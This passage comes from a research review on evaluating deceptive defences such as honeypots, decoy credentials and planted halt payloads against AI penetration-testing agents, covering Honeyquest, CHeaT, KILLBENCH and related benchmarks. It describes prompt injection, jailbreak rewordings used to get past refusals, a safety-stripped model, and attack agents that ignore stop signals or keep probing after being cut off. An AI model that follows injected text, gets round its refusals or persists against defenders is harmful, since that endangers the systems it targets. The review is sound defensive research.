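A questionnaire is another form of single-response test. *Honeyquest* (Kahlhofer and Achleitner, 2024) used one to measure how tempting a trap is without building it into a working system. Its 47 participants looked at static material, such as a server log, and chose the lines they would attack. The material covered 25 deception techniques and 19 real security risks. When traps were present, participants were on average about 22% less likely to find a real weakness.

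Prinos, Brush and Denton of the security company Horizon3.ai put the same kind of questions to 21 models in *Honeyquest for LLMs* (2026). The figures below come from *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), the company's July summary of the results for security executives. The researchers released a third version of the paper in October, so its figures may now differ. The models made 10,962 decisions on 174 queries, which works out to three answers per query from each model. Repeated answers show how consistent a model is, but they add no new traps, so the number of queries is a better guide to the breadth of the evidence.

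| Measure | 21 models | 47 people |
|---|---|---|
| Traps marked for attack | 78.5% | 37% |
| Real weaknesses identified | 77.6% | 44% |
| Change in attacks on real weaknesses when traps were present | +9.9%, not statistically significant | −22% |

The models marked traps more than twice as often as people did, but part of that difference may come from a readiness to mark lines of any kind. The models marked traps and real weaknesses at almost the same rate, while people marked traps 84% as often as real weaknesses, so the two groups differ less in this ratio than in how often they marked traps. The rate at which each group marked harmless lines would show how much of the difference comes from indiscriminate marking, but the brief does not give it.

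The central finding is that when a model's reasoning identified a trap, the model still marked it for attack 73.4% of the time and avoided it only 20% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 recognised traps in 98% of its reasoning and attacked 73% of them, while Llama 4 Maverick recognised traps in only 10% and attacked 68%. Across the 21 models, the rank correlation between recognising traps and avoiding them was +0.08, which is close to none. A model's statement that something looks like a trap is therefore poor evidence that it would avoid the trap, so tests of a defence have to score the action the model chooses.

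The brief goes further and says that a model's awareness of a trap revealed "essentially nothing" about whether the model would resist it. The correlation is too weak a basis for that claim, because with only 21 models the data are compatible with anything from a moderate negative relationship to a moderate positive one (roughly −0.4 to +0.5). A correlation across models also does not show whether suspicion changes a given model's behaviour. To find that out, a tester would compare how the same model behaves on traps it flagged and on similar traps it did not flag.

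It is also unclear what the study counted as recognition. The brief gives four examples of the models' reasoning, and in two of them a model attacks the line it suspected. In one, an unnamed model calls a conspicuously named file an obvious honeypot and still marks it for attack. In the other, Claude Opus 4.7 considers that a very old server version may be a honeypot's banner but decides to probe it anyway. In the third example, Kimi K2.5 correctly flags two lines as bait but then attacks a different line, which is also a trap. In the fourth, Claude Opus 4.8 states that nothing in the material looks like deliberate bait. If the study counted cases like Kimi's as recognising a trap and attacking it anyway, the 73.4% figure overstates the gap between recognition and action. Scoring suspicion and action separately for each line would avoid this.

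### What a questionnaire can and cannot show

Marking a line in a questionnaire sets off no alarm and takes none of the attacker's time, so a model may sensibly mark a suspicious line in case it is real. In a live attack, an agent might investigate the same line more cautiously, or leave it until it has tried everything else. The questionnaire results support the claim that the models considered these traps worth attacking when someone showed them the traps, which is narrower than the brief's conclusion that deception "will reliably catch" an AI attacker.

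The format also leaves out most parts of an attack agent. hrbrmstr (2026), in *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers*, points out that each model received one fixed prompt and answered in a single turn, without tools or memory. The questions covered the search for a way in but nothing after a break-in. Prinos and colleagues call for follow-up work that runs the models in a harness. A questionnaire also cannot establish whether an agent would go out of its way to reach a trap. Ghifiardi tested this with agents in a live laboratory, where a genuine weakness was within reach and the traps were optional.

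The study's results conflict with those of a Tracebit experiment in which, according to hrbrmstr, telling AI attackers that decoys might be present sharply reduced their success, with a large drop for Claude Opus 4.7. In the study's questionnaire, the same model suspected a trap and marked it anyway. Prinos and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and say it needs a dedicated study, since the environment, prompt and kinds of deception all differed.

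A questionnaire works well for comparing traps, though, because every model and every person can see the same material. According to the brief, the models took the bait in 87% of cases when it was in .htaccess files, which hold settings for a web server, and in 70% when it was in HTTP requests. A tester can also change one thing at a time. *Rouxii* (2026) uses a pair of questions with the same target and evidence, only one of which warns the agent about deception, so any difference in the answers comes from the warning.

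### Cheap screening across many models

Single-response tests are useful mainly because they are so quick. Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025), in *USENIX Security ’25 Artifact Appendix*, estimate that rerunning the main CHeaT test takes five minutes of a person's time and ten minutes of computing. Each trial on a whole machine takes a person more than an hour. At that rate, trying each of the 249 payloads in six whole attacks would take nearly 1,500 hours. Screening the payloads first and testing only the best ten in whole attacks would cut this to about 60 hours.

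The low cost also lets a tester repeat the screening whenever a new model appears. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues published their payloads and test items in June 2025, together with the tool that plants the payloads. They included a notebook that loads a saved state from the middle of a PentestGPT attack, where a tester can add a payload and see which command the agent produces next. This still tests only one response, but the model now has the history of an attack in its context, which is closer to the conditions in which a payload would be used.

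The training data of models trained since June 2025 may include these published payloads, so a low score could mean that a model has memorised the examples, not that it has learned to resist the technique. Testing new payloads that use the same techniques would help to distinguish these explanations. If the new payloads work and the published ones don't, the technique is still worth testing.

Screening is most useful for discarding payloads. If a payload rarely affects any current model that has just read it, there is little reason to spend hours testing it in whole attacks. Payloads whose effect builds up over several steps are the exception, because a single-response test would discard them before that effect appeared.

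## Why single-response results mispredict whole attacks

A payload that passes screening may have its intended effect in 80% of responses but stop far fewer than 80% of attacks. For the payload to stop an attack, the agent has to read it and act on it, and that action has to change the outcome. A single-response test measures only how often the agent acts on a payload that the tester has given it.

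When the aim is to stop attacks, the three rates multiply:

share of runs in which the payload prevents a breach = share of runs with exposure × share of exposed runs in which the agent acts on the payload × share of those runs in which acting on it prevents a breach

Suppose an agent reads the payload in 50% of runs and acts on it in 80% of those, and acting on it prevents a breach in 25% of cases. The payload then prevents a breach in 0.50 × 0.80 × 0.25 = 10% of runs, so an attack success rate of 60% in the control runs would fall to 50%. The 25% is low partly because some agents find another way in, and partly because 40% of the attacks would have failed anyway. The 80% may not hold in a real attack, because the tester chooses the rest of the model's context in a single-response test, while the agent's own history fills it in an attack.

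Ghifiardi's experiment with a planted key is a rare case in which all three rates are known. The agent read the key in all 20 runs (100%), and the key exposed the attacker in 19 of them (95%), but it prevented no more thefts than hardening alone (0%). A tester who knew only the 95% figure would have expected the key to prevent thefts.

Lee and colleagues distinguish "delivery" (whether the agent reads the payload) from "compliance" (whether it acts on it). They put the payload in the second web page of every run, so that any agent that had not already refused would read it, and they describe their halt rates as an upper bound on the effect in practice. This is correct for one payload that the agent meets once, but a site with payloads on many pages gives the agent several chances to halt, so its overall rate could be higher. They did not measure whether the harmful task succeeded, because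 a payload can disturb an agent's planning without halting it. To separate the two effects, they would have needed a matching run without the payload for every trial, which was not feasible at the benchmark's scale.

An agent can also act on a payload and still succeed. *AgentTrap* (2026) describes a test in which a web page with a real flaw stayed reachable throughout, alongside an endpoint that the defender controlled. The defence captured the attacker's API key in 18.8% of runs, but the share of attacks that reached their objective fell only from 95.8% to 79.2%.

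### Adding up the chances over many traps

A defender can plant many payloads, so a payload that rarely works might still be useful in large numbers. The usual way to estimate the combined effect is

chance that at least one payload works = 1 − (1 − p)^k

where p is the success rate of one payload and k is the number of payloads the agent reads. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues make this kind of estimate for their strongest combined adversary, a version of PentestGPT on GPT-4o that used several methods of spotting payloads together. The payloads worked against it in 14.19% of cases. They argue that this is still too high for the attacker, since the cumulative rate after ten traps is 78.35%. The formula gives exactly that figure:

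1 − (1 − 0.1419)^10 = 1 − 0.2165 = 78.35%

The 78.35% is therefore calculated as if the ten traps were independent trials. Elsewhere the paper gives the single-trap rate for the same attacker as 14.46%, which would make the total 79.0%, but this small discrepancy matters much less than the assumption of independence.

An attacker that resists one trap is probably better than average at resisting others, because the same model, with the same instructions and filters, faces them all. The attackers that remain after several traps are therefore increasingly the resistant ones. This makes independence implausible, since it would mean that an attacker that has resisted nine traps is as likely to fall for the tenth as it was for the first.

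A beta-binomial model allows for this by drawing each attacker's susceptibility from a beta distribution, with a correlation that describes how much attackers differ. At a correlation of 0, all attackers are equally susceptible, and at 1, each attacker falls for either every trap or none. With an average susceptibility of 14.19% and a correlation of 0.3, an attacker that fell for one trap has a 40% chance of falling for another, while an attacker that resisted one has a 10% chance.

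The two parameters of the beta distribution follow from the average and the correlation:

α = 0.1419 × (1 ÷ 0.3 − 1) = 0.331

β = 0.8581 × (1 ÷ 0.3 − 1) = 2.002

The chance of resisting all ten traps is the product of (β + i) ÷ (α + β + i) for i from 0 to 9:

0.858 × 0.901 × 0.924 × 0.938 × 0.948 × 0.955 × 0.960 × 0.965 × 0.968 × 0.971 = 0.527

At least one trap therefore works on about 47% of attackers. The tenth trap catches only 3% of those that resisted the first nine.

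The average rate for a single trap is the same 14.19% in every row of this table:

| Assumption | At least one of ten traps works |
|---|---|
| Independent trials, agent reads every trap | 78% |
| Independent trials, agent reads each trap half the time | 52% |
| Correlation of 0.3 between traps, agent reads every trap | 47% |
| Correlation of 0.3, agent reads each trap half the time | 36% |
| 14.19% of attackers always fall for traps, the rest never do | 14% |

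In the last row, the nine extra traps add nothing. Every row is compatible with a single-response average of 14.19%, so a defender who has only that average cannot tell whether ten traps are worth planting.

The correlation of 0.3 is an illustration, but there is evidence that attackers differ a great deal. In Lee and colleagues' tests, the average conditional halt rate was 46.2% for GPT-5.2 and 8.9% for Gemma4. Suppose half of all attackers use each model, each attacker reads ten payloads, and the trials are independent within each model. At least one payload would work on 99.8% of the GPT-5.2 attackers and 61% of the Gemma4 attackers, or 80% overall. Treating all trials as independent at the pooled average rate of 27.6% gives 96% instead. The difference between the models alone produces a correlation of about 0.17 in this example. The example exaggerates that difference because it uses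 the two most extreme models in the study, but real attackers also differ in their harnesses and instructions.

The results in *AgentTrap* are closer to the last row of the table. The defence captured API keys from only two of the harnesses, partly because some harnesses isolate the agent from sensitive credentials. Against such a harness, planting the same payload ten times would achieve no more than planting it once.

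Unlike differences between attackers, differences between payloads raise the chance that at least one trap works. If five of the ten traps never work and the other five each work 28.38% of the time, the average is still 14.19%, but with independent trials that chance rises to 81%. A defender therefore gains more from techniques that exploit different weaknesses than from ten rewordings of one technique.

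Even a correct cumulative rate does not measure how many attacks the defence stops, because a false statement in the agent's notes can count as a success even if the attack continues. If one in four such successes ended the attack, ten independent traps would stop about 30% of attacks, not 78%.

### What the agent can do between traps

The formula also leaves out the agent's own choices. An agent that chooses its own path may never read the payload, as when one of Ghifiardi's agents ignored every decoy beside a real leak. Xie and colleagues, cited in *Say Shibboleth*, let attack agents skip hosts they suspect of being honeypots. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026) criticises earlier research for often treating the ability to recognise deception as fixed. An attacker with limited resources could instead estimate how likely each machine is to be a decoy and choose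 its targets accordingly. A single-response test removes this choice because the tester has already selected what the agent reads.

Recognising one trap might also make an agent distrust everything that follows. If it spots the third of ten traps and becomes suspicious, the remaining seven will work less often than a single-response test predicts. The agent might also avoid real weaknesses, which would help the defender.

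The evidence on this point is mixed. Roh and colleagues found that ARTEX's doubts about planted secrets came from checking whether the system behaved consistently. In one run, it stopped trusting a debugging page because the page returned the same secret for every request and reported success even for a closed port. Ten reports described some item as a decoy or trap, but five of them presented another planted value as genuine. In one of the five, ARTEX tried a leaked administrator password, concluded from the failed login that it was a decoy, and then reported a planted key from the same file as real. But Roh and colleagues coded only the final reports and did not reconstruct the order in which ARTEX met the items, so the results do not show how recognising one trap affected its response to the next.

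A misled agent can also recover. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues gave PentestGPT a file server with an enticingly named folder that contained 250 more folders, each inside the last. Over 20 trials, the agent consistently followed them to the bottom. A single-response test would show that the agent opens the first folder, but not how long it stays or what it does afterwards. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues claim only that such a diversion delays an attack, since the agent can return to its other leads.

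Roh and colleagues' experiments suggest that capable agents often recover after being misled. Their basic defence had valid runs on 30 of the tasks that ARTEX had completed without a defence. In 22 of these, ARTEX still developed a working exploit despite the decoys and false secrets, though only against the isolated copy. The router protected the real application, and testing how ARTEX responds to a false secret would not have measured the router's effect. Other agents recover poorly. Three of Ghifiardi's agents sent 58 more requests after the system had cut them off, and some of those requests reused the planted key that had exposed the agents.

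Finally, an agent can lose the payload from memory, so that a payload read at step 5 has no influence on a decision at step 30. PentestGPT's chat history keeps only the last five commands, so information that does not reach its task list soon disappears. In Roh and colleagues' defended runs, the value they extracted from ARTEX's records was a planted secret in 55 cases. In 18 of these, the secret appeared only in raw tool output, and ARTEX never recorded it as a finding.

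### When one response understates the effect

Memory can also help the defender, because an agent that writes false information into its notes may read it again at every later step. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues observed that agents remembered a false statement and kept taking it into account, even when it came from an unlikely place, such as a comment about a security flaw in an unrelated web page. PentestGPT keeps every potential lead in its task list without assessing whether it is genuine, so false leads accumulate and the agent may later plan around machines or passwords that do not exist.

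One of their experiments shows how large the accumulated effect can be. They gave PentestGPT a short task list with one obviously valuable item, logging in with verified credentials. They then added irrelevant tasks, such as checking fictitious ports or misleading version numbers, and recorded which task the agent chose after each addition. At first it always chose the login. After about 60 additions, it did so only about 20% of the time, although the login was still on the list and the list, at roughly 10,000 tokens, was far below the model's context limit. Testing a single response to any one of the irrelevant tasks might have shown no effect on the agent's choice.

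In this experiment, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues added the extra tasks to the list themselves. In a real attack, the agent would have to find the false leads and record them. The experiment therefore measures the damage from a cluttered list, but not how many payloads a defender would need to clutter it.

The effect of a circular trail also appears only after several steps. When each file referred to the next and the last referred back to the first, GPT-4o sometimes recognised the loop but followed it again to double-check. Running in PentestGPT, it began to invent hidden files after three rounds and hidden credentials after eight.

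False information might outlast the attack in which the agent found it. In 147 of Roh and colleagues' 176 ARTEX runs, the shared installation returned records from other tasks. A false entry from one target could therefore appear during an attack on another. Roh and colleagues did not test whether this happened, and they point out that old records can help an attacker as well as mislead it.

### Payloads tested at both levels

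The most direct way to measure the gap is to test the same payloads on single responses and in whole attacks. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues come closest to doing this. They planted ten payloads on each practice machine, taken from a shortlist that scored 86.4% against GPT-4o on single responses. PentestGPT, also running on GPT-4o, made no break-ins in 33 defended runs, compared with 14 in 33 control runs.

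Ayzenshteyn and colleagues treat this result as confirmation that the effects of payloads add up, but it is compatible with a wide range of rates for a single payload. Suppose each payload independently stopped an attack only 20% of the time. Ten payloads would let through only 11% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded (0.8^10), or one or two of the 14. The chance of seeing no break-ins would be about one in five. The whole-attack test therefore cannot distinguish a payload that works 86% of the time from one that works 20% of the time. They saw the agent's task list fill up with false leads, but they do not report how many of the ten payloads it read in each run or how many it acted on. Those counts would have let them use the whole attacks to check the single-response rates.

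*Beyond Belief* (2026) compares two other levels, stated belief and action, using false notices of the kind that might mislead an honest user's model. Five models first rated the credibility of each notice, then received a related user request and simulated tools for acting on it. For four of the five, each additional point of credibility multiplied the odds of acting by between 2.3 and 16.9. Within each of these models, stated belief therefore predicted action. The near-zero correlation in the Honeyquest results was across models, so the two findings are compatible.

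The prediction was unreliable, however. Gemini-3.6-Flash acted on 48% of the false notices about logistics, although it had rated them low, at 1.70 on average. It refused every attack that involved credentials or payments. The kind of action seems to have mattered more than how much the model believed the notice. Asking for a rating also made harmful action less likely. A tester who asks an agent whether a payload looks genuine may therefore make it more cautious than it would be in an attack, and so underestimate how well the defence works.

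### Single-turn and multi-step results for honest agents

Researchers who protect honest agents have found a similar gap. Li and Zhao (2026), in *The Autonomy Tax*, studied small models trained to resist prompt injection. They report that models trained this way reject more than 90% of attacks in single-turn tests and wrongly refuse less than 5% of harmless inputs. They then gave the models 97 harmless tasks, such as banking and travel bookings, with a limit of ten steps. To see whether suspicious wording would disrupt the agents, they added attack-like phrases to about 30% of the tool outputs.

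The table compares models trained with StruQ or SecAlign with the original models. A valid first action is a correctly formed command in the first step, before the agent has read any tool output.

| Model | Training | Valid first actions | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None added | 96.9% | 86.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | StruQ | 22.7% | 80.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | SecAlign | 52.6% | 63.9% |
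| Mistral 7B | None added | 97.9% | 50.5% |
| Mistral 7B | StruQ | 23.7% | 14.4% |
| Mistral 7B | SecAlign | 53.6% | 1.0% |

For both models, SecAlign produced more than twice as many valid first actions as StruQ but completed fewer tasks. Anyone choosing between them by the first response alone would have picked the one that did worse over the whole task.

The harness lets the model try again after a failure, and the difference comes from what happens next. Llama 3 with StruQ failed the first step on 75 of the 97 tasks but completed 78, so it must have recovered on at least 56. Mistral with SecAlign started 52 tasks correctly but finished only one. StruQ's first failures were mostly malformed commands, while SecAlign's were refusals. It may be easier to correct a command than to reverse a refusal, but that can't fully explain the results, because Mistral with StruQ also produced malformed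 commands and rarely recovered. Li and Zhao emphasise loops in which the model repeats the same failure, but their results for Llama with StruQ show that a model can also complete a task after a poor first response.

Some of the gap may come from easy test sets rather than the number of steps. On a set of deliberately difficult prompts, Llama 3 with StruQ refused only 37.4% of attacks and wrongly refused 70.5% of harmless technical texts. Harder single-turn tests would have revealed part of the problem without running an agent.

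When defending against attack agents, how the harness responds to a failure can matter as much as the failure itself. A payload that makes a model refuse in half of single responses might end nearly every attack if each retry leads to another refusal, but very few if the harness clears the context and starts again. A single-response test gives the payload the same score in both cases.

The numbers in Li and Zhao's study do not apply to attack agents. The failures in that study come from training, which affects the model at every step, while a planted payload has no effect until the agent encounters it and may stop having one later. Attackers can choose models without that training, and their agents often have far more than ten steps to recover. Attackers also need less reliability than companies do. An agent that fails on 80% of its tasks is of little use for booking travel, but an attacker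 who can run it against many targets still breaks into one in five.

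## Testing a defence inside a fixed sequence of steps

In a fixed-sequence test, the agent works through a task in several steps, and the tester fixes the step at which it reads the payload. Unlike in a single-response test, the agent has a history of earlier steps and a chance to recover afterwards. Because the tester makes sure the agent reads the payload, the result still isolates what happens next. The runs can end soon after that point, so they also cost less than whole attacks. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reports 460 short runs with simulated tools, which took about 25 minutes and cost less than $0.36 in model fees.

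The main example with malicious agents is KILLBENCH, a benchmark Lee and colleagues built to measure halt rates. Most other studies of this kind, including Rashidi's, test whether hostile text can mislead an honest agent. Their success rates don't apply to attack agents, but the researchers had to solve the same design problems.

### Making sure the agent reads the payload

Rashidi planted an instruction in the output of one of the first five tool calls and ran 20 tasks at each position on GPT-4o-mini. The last column shows the number of successes divided by the number of agents that got far enough to read the instruction.

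| Position of the payload | Agents that reached it | Agents that followed it | Share of all 20 runs | Share of exposed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First tool call | 18 | 12 | 60% | 67% |
| Second | 7 | 4 | 20% | 57% |
| Third | 7 | 2 | 10% | 29% |
| Fourth | 4 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Fifth | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Most of the sharp drop in success rate between the first and second positions comes from agents that finished before they reached the payload. Among exposed agents, the rate fell only from 67% to 57%. The later rows contain too few exposed agents to show a trend, because each task needed only three tool calls and few agents made a fourth or fifth.

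Testers can avoid this problem in several ways. Lee and colleagues put the payload on the second web page of every run. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) describes a harness that hands the agent a planted document as if its own search had found it. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where You Inject Matters*, ran each of their coding tasks three times without a payload and used only the files the agent opened every time.

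If an agent opens a file in three clean runs, that is weak evidence that it will open the file again. An agent that opens it 37% of the time has a 5% chance of opening it in all three runs (0.37³). Models also differ in which files they open. Gemini-3.1-Pro opened the project's README and TODO files in fewer than 5% of runs, but it opened the code and data files in 77% to 88%. A tester who checked exposure on another model would have overestimated how often Gemini read a payload in the README.

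Testers therefore have to confirm from the log that the agent was exposed to the payload in each run. Guo and colleagues counted a payload as read only if its exact text appeared in what the agent had retrieved. Lee and colleagues searched for the payload's text in the version of the page that the harness gave the model, and so could also identify the step at which exposure happened.

### Early or late in the run

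Studies disagree about whether a payload works better early or late. *ToolHazard* (2026) found that injected instructions succeeded more often when the agent met them earlier. In *VPI-Bench* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.5 was more vulnerable to late payloads and Sonnet 3.7 to early ones. Guo and colleagues tried 24 reading orders in 1,440 runs and found little difference. An early payload also reaches more agents, as in Rashidi's test, so a higher raw success rate for early payloads doesn't show that agents are more likely to follow them.

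Where an instruction is placed seems to matter more than when it appears. GPT-5.4 followed an identically worded unsafe instruction 2.6 times as often in a README or TODO file as in a code or data file. Position within a document also had an effect. In one set of tasks, GPT-4o followed 51.2% of instructions at the end and 39.5% of those at the start. These results add to the doubts about Ayzenshteyn and colleagues' conclusion that the choice of data point had little effect.

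A tester should therefore keep the payload in the same kind of place when measuring the effect of timing, but put it where attackers would meet it when predicting how a defence will perform. For example, if agents in control runs usually read the server's banner at step 2 and a configuration file at step 25, a payload for the banner belongs at step 2 and one for the file at step 25.

### How much history comes first

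The amount of text already in an agent's context can change the agent's behaviour before it reads any payload. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) added up to 200,000 tokens of filler to tasks that agents could complete without it. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the paper's summary, or to about 40% according to its main text.

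Besides the change in refusals, Grok 4 Fast completed none of the harmless tasks with 200,000 tokens of random filler. A payload placed after that much history would appear to stop every attack, even if it were blank. The control runs therefore need the same history as the defended runs, with only the payload removed.

Filler text is a poor substitute for an attack agent's real history, because its content and position affect how well a model performs. GPT-4.1-nano performed better with ordinary prose as filler than with random tokens, and worst when the filler described other tasks. Filler placed after the task reduced performance more than filler placed before it. An attack agent's history also comes after its instructions and contains many possible tasks, so the tester should take it from recorded attacks and try more than one length.

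### How long to watch after exposure

The harness in KILLBENCH lets the model retry up to three times, so an agent that refuses once may carry on at the next attempt. Lee and colleagues therefore count a refusal as a halt only if no later action advances the task. Clicking, typing and scrolling count as advancing the task, but doing nothing or sending a message to the user does not.

Suppose that 100 agents read a payload, 20 stop for good, and 40 pause but have a 50% chance of resuming at each further attempt. Scoring the runs immediately gives a halt rate of 60%. After three further attempts, about five of the 40 are still paused and the rate is 25%. After five attempts, it is about 21%. The tester can choose a run length by extending pilot runs until further steps hardly change the halt rate.

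Ending a test too early can also hide a delayed effect. Lee and colleagues count immediate halts, which come within one step after exposure, separately from later ones. Against an agent whose model had no safety training left, one payload caused an immediate halt in 36.4% of runs, and a further 18.9% of runs halted later. The 36.4% figure matters to a defender who needs to stop the agent before its next action. The 55.3% total is relevant to a claim that the agent eventually stops, but that claim depends more on the control runs because later halts have had more time to arise from other causes.

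Testing a payload that misleads an agent takes more steps than testing one that halts it. If a false version number leads the agent into a ten-step detour, a test that ends after three steps will show that the agent acted on it, but not how much time the agent lost.

### Resuming a recorded attack

A tester can record one attack and restart it just before exposure, rather than run the agent from the start each time. This is possible because, as Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025) explain in *Breaking Agent Backbones*, an LLM keeps no memory between calls, so the harness sends it everything it needs at every step. Anyone who saves that input can put the model back in the same situation.

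Bazinska and colleagues used this to build "threat snapshots", each containing an agent's full context at one step and a place to insert hostile text. They tested 34 models on 30 snapshots and scored only the next output, so this is still a single-response test, although the model has a realistic history. *From Local Skills to Long-Horizon Web Tasks* (2026) goes further by replaying a web agent's recorded actions up to a chosen point and letting the agent continue from there, but its purpose is to help agents learn long tasks. The notebook that Ayzenshteyn and colleagues published restores an attack in progress but shows only the next command. No published test of a planted defence seems to restore an attack and then let it continue, although the parts needed to build one exist.

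Such a test could work as follows:

1. Run the attack without the payload, and save both the agent's context and a copy of the target machine at every step.
2. Choose the step at which the agent reads the data point that will hold the payload.
3. Restore the context and the machine from just before that step. If the harness keeps notes or a task list outside the model, restore those too.
4. Plant the payload on the machine, so that the agent finds the same text if it looks again.
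5. Continue the run for a fixed number of steps, then restore the same state and continue without the payload.

A test needs to restore the machine's state as well as the conversation. If the agent has created a file or logged in to a server, its next commands will fail on a fresh machine, and those failures may look like an effect of the payload.

The method gives each defended run a control with the same earlier steps, and it saves steps overall. Suppose the agent reads the payload at step 30 and the tester watches until step 40. Running 20 attacks with the payload and 20 without takes 1,600 steps. Recording 20 attacks up to step 30 takes 600, and continuing each one twice for ten steps, once with the payload and once without, takes another 400, for a total of 1,000. The recordings and controls can be reused for the next payload, which then adds 200 steps instead of 800.

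Using 20 separate recordings matters because continuing one recording 20 times would show only how the agent behaves after one particular history. Switching to another backend model at the restart is risky, since the new model has to continue from decisions it might not have made. Some providers don't release a model's full reasoning, so the saved context may lack something the original model had.

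### How KILLBENCH works

KILLBENCH contains 550 malicious and 250 harmless web tasks. Lee and colleagues made the malicious tasks by rewriting each of 55 requests in ten ways, using known jailbreaks (wordings meant to get round a model's refusals). They did this because models refused many of the direct requests before reaching the payload. The tasks cover bias, cybercrime, harassment, illegal activity, misinformation, divisive content, collecting personal data and scanning websites for security flaws. Only some of these tasks resemble an attack on a computer system.

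They ran the malicious tasks with four agent configurations:

- a default agent that reads the page as text
- the same agent with instructions to ignore any stop signal on a page
- an agent that also sees images of the page
- an agent using an "uncensored" model, from which someone has removed the safety training.

The first three configurations each ran on four backend models and the last on one, for a total of 13 pairings. The four payloads were a command to stop that imitates a system message, a legal notice that forbids automated access, a string of characters optimised to trigger refusals, and AutoGuard. AutoGuard came from an automated search that tried many texts on a group of models and kept the one that halted agents most widely. None of those models appeared in the final test.

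Each run had one of four outcomes: the agent stopped before reading the payload, stopped on reading it, stopped later or never stopped. A judge LLM labelled each step as a refusal or not. On a sample of 100 steps, its labels agreed well with a human annotator's (a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

The table gives the conditional halt rate, which leaves out runs that stopped before exposure. The figures for each configuration are averages over its backend models, calculated from the published results.

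| Payload | Default | Told to ignore stop signals | With images | Uncensored | Mean of 13 pairings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGuard | 56.8% | 16.4% | 70.0% | 39.5% | 47.1% |
| Imitation system message | 62.9% | 7.7% | 70.7% | 36.4% | 46.3% |
| Legal notice | 29.6% | 6.9% | 36.7% | 0.2% | 22.6% |
| Optimised string | 4.6% | 3.4% | 4.0% | 0.0% | 3.7% |

AutoGuard's average lead of 0.8 points over a handwritten message is too small to matter, and the results for both vary widely between backend models. The legal notice had almost no effect on the uncensored model, which suggests that the notice relies on safety training. The optimised string failed almost everywhere. Lee and colleagues had tuned it on a small open model, and even on that model in its original setting, it halted only about 14% of runs. A black-box defender could not tune such a string, because the tuning requires the model's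 weights.

### Baselines that don't fit

Without a payload, Gemma4 ran 99.5% of the malicious tasks to the end, Grok-4.3 92.7%, Qwen3.6 60.5% and GPT-5.2 37.8%. The baselines for GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.6 conflict with the other results. With the optimised string on the page, GPT-5.2 ran 57% to 65% of tasks to the end, depending on the configuration, and Qwen3.6 ran 88% to 91%, although the string is meant to stop agents. Refusals before exposure should be equally common with and without a payload, because the runs don't differ until the second page. But GPT-5.2 stopped before exposure in 19% to 32% of runs with a payload, and it stopped in 62.2% of runs without one.

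The cause is unclear, but the baseline may come from a different mix of tasks. GPT-5.2 did refuse about 60% of the bias and cybercrime tasks at the start, but Qwen3.6 refused few tasks in any category, so a different mix would not explain its gap. If the runs with the optimised string are more reliable, counting every stop as a success would give a blank payload a success rate of about 40% on GPT-5.2 rather than 62%, which is still a large error.

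Subtracting these baselines from the results with a payload is therefore unsafe. The optimised string is a better comparison because it went through the same procedure as the other payloads and had very little effect. With the default agent on GPT-5.2, the string's conditional halt rate was 11.0%, compared with 96.6% for the imitation system message. The problem with the baselines cannot explain a difference that large.

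### The cost to harmless tasks

Lee and colleagues ran the harmless tasks only on GPT-5.2, which completed 78.66% of them on clean pages. The table lists the loss caused by each payload next to the halt rate of the default malicious agent on the same model.

| Payload | Malicious runs halted after exposure | Harmless tasks completed | Share of harmless successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGuard | 82.8% | 22.00% | 72% |
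| Imitation system message | 96.6% | 0.80% | 99% |
| Legal notice | 73.5% | 1.60% | 98% |
| Optimised string | 11.0% | 48.39% | 38% |

Only AutoGuard affected malicious tasks more than harmless ones, and the difference was small. The comparison is rough because one column counts halts and the other counts failed tasks. Lee and colleagues suggest limiting the disruption to harmless tasks by planting payloads only on sensitive pages, such as those for payments or bulk exports. That would spare honest agents that never visit those pages, but not those with a legitimate reason to visit them.

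The last row also shows a weakness in the halt rate. The optimised string rarely halted a malicious agent, but it reduced the honest agent's successes by more than a third. It may have disrupted malicious tasks too, but KILLBENCH would not show this because it does not measure harm.

The results also come from a single run of each task for every payload and pairing, so they don't show how much the rates would vary on a repeat. The 550 tasks are ten versions each of 55 requests. For a rate near 50%, the margin of error would be about 4 points if all the tasks were independent, and about 13 points if all ten versions of a request always had the same outcome. The true margin is somewhere between the two, which is small enough to distinguish AutoGuard from the optimised string but not from the imitation system message.

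### A task list that keeps growing

Ayzenshteyn and colleagues' experiment with PentestGPT's task list is also a fixed-sequence test, because they controlled what entered the list. The rate at which PentestGPT chose the obviously best task fell from 100% to about 20% once the list reached about 10,000 tokens, or 60 tasks.

All four models in the experiment dated from 2024. Their context windows ranged from 128,000 to 2 million tokens, so even the longest list, at 24,000 tokens, filled less than a fifth of the smallest window. Gemini 1.5 Pro still struggled to choose the right task, even though it had by far the largest window.

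The 20% figure may not apply to current attack agents. Hadeliya and colleagues found that models from 2025 differed widely in how they coped with long inputs. With 200,000 tokens of random filler, DeepSeek-V3.1's success on harmless tasks fell by 10 percentage points, while GPT-4.1-nano's fell from 80% to 40%. These results show that the length at which performance breaks down depends on the model. They don't show that newer models would pass the task-list test, because random filler is probably easier to ignore than a list of tempting leads.

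The harness may also have affected the result. PentestGPT stores its leads in one long text, whereas ARTEX's planner reads from a graph of findings. If the graph returns only the findings relevant to a decision, the same 60 false leads may do less damage. A defender who plans to flood an agent with false leads needs to repeat the test with current models in the harnesses that attackers use.

A repeat of the experiment could also test whether distraction or length reduces the agent's accuracy. One version of the list would contain irrelevant tasks, and another would contain the same number of tokens of neutral text. If only the irrelevant tasks reduced accuracy, the cause would be distraction. The tester should also vary the best task's position in the list, since models may be more likely to choose items near the end.

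### An upper bound on halting

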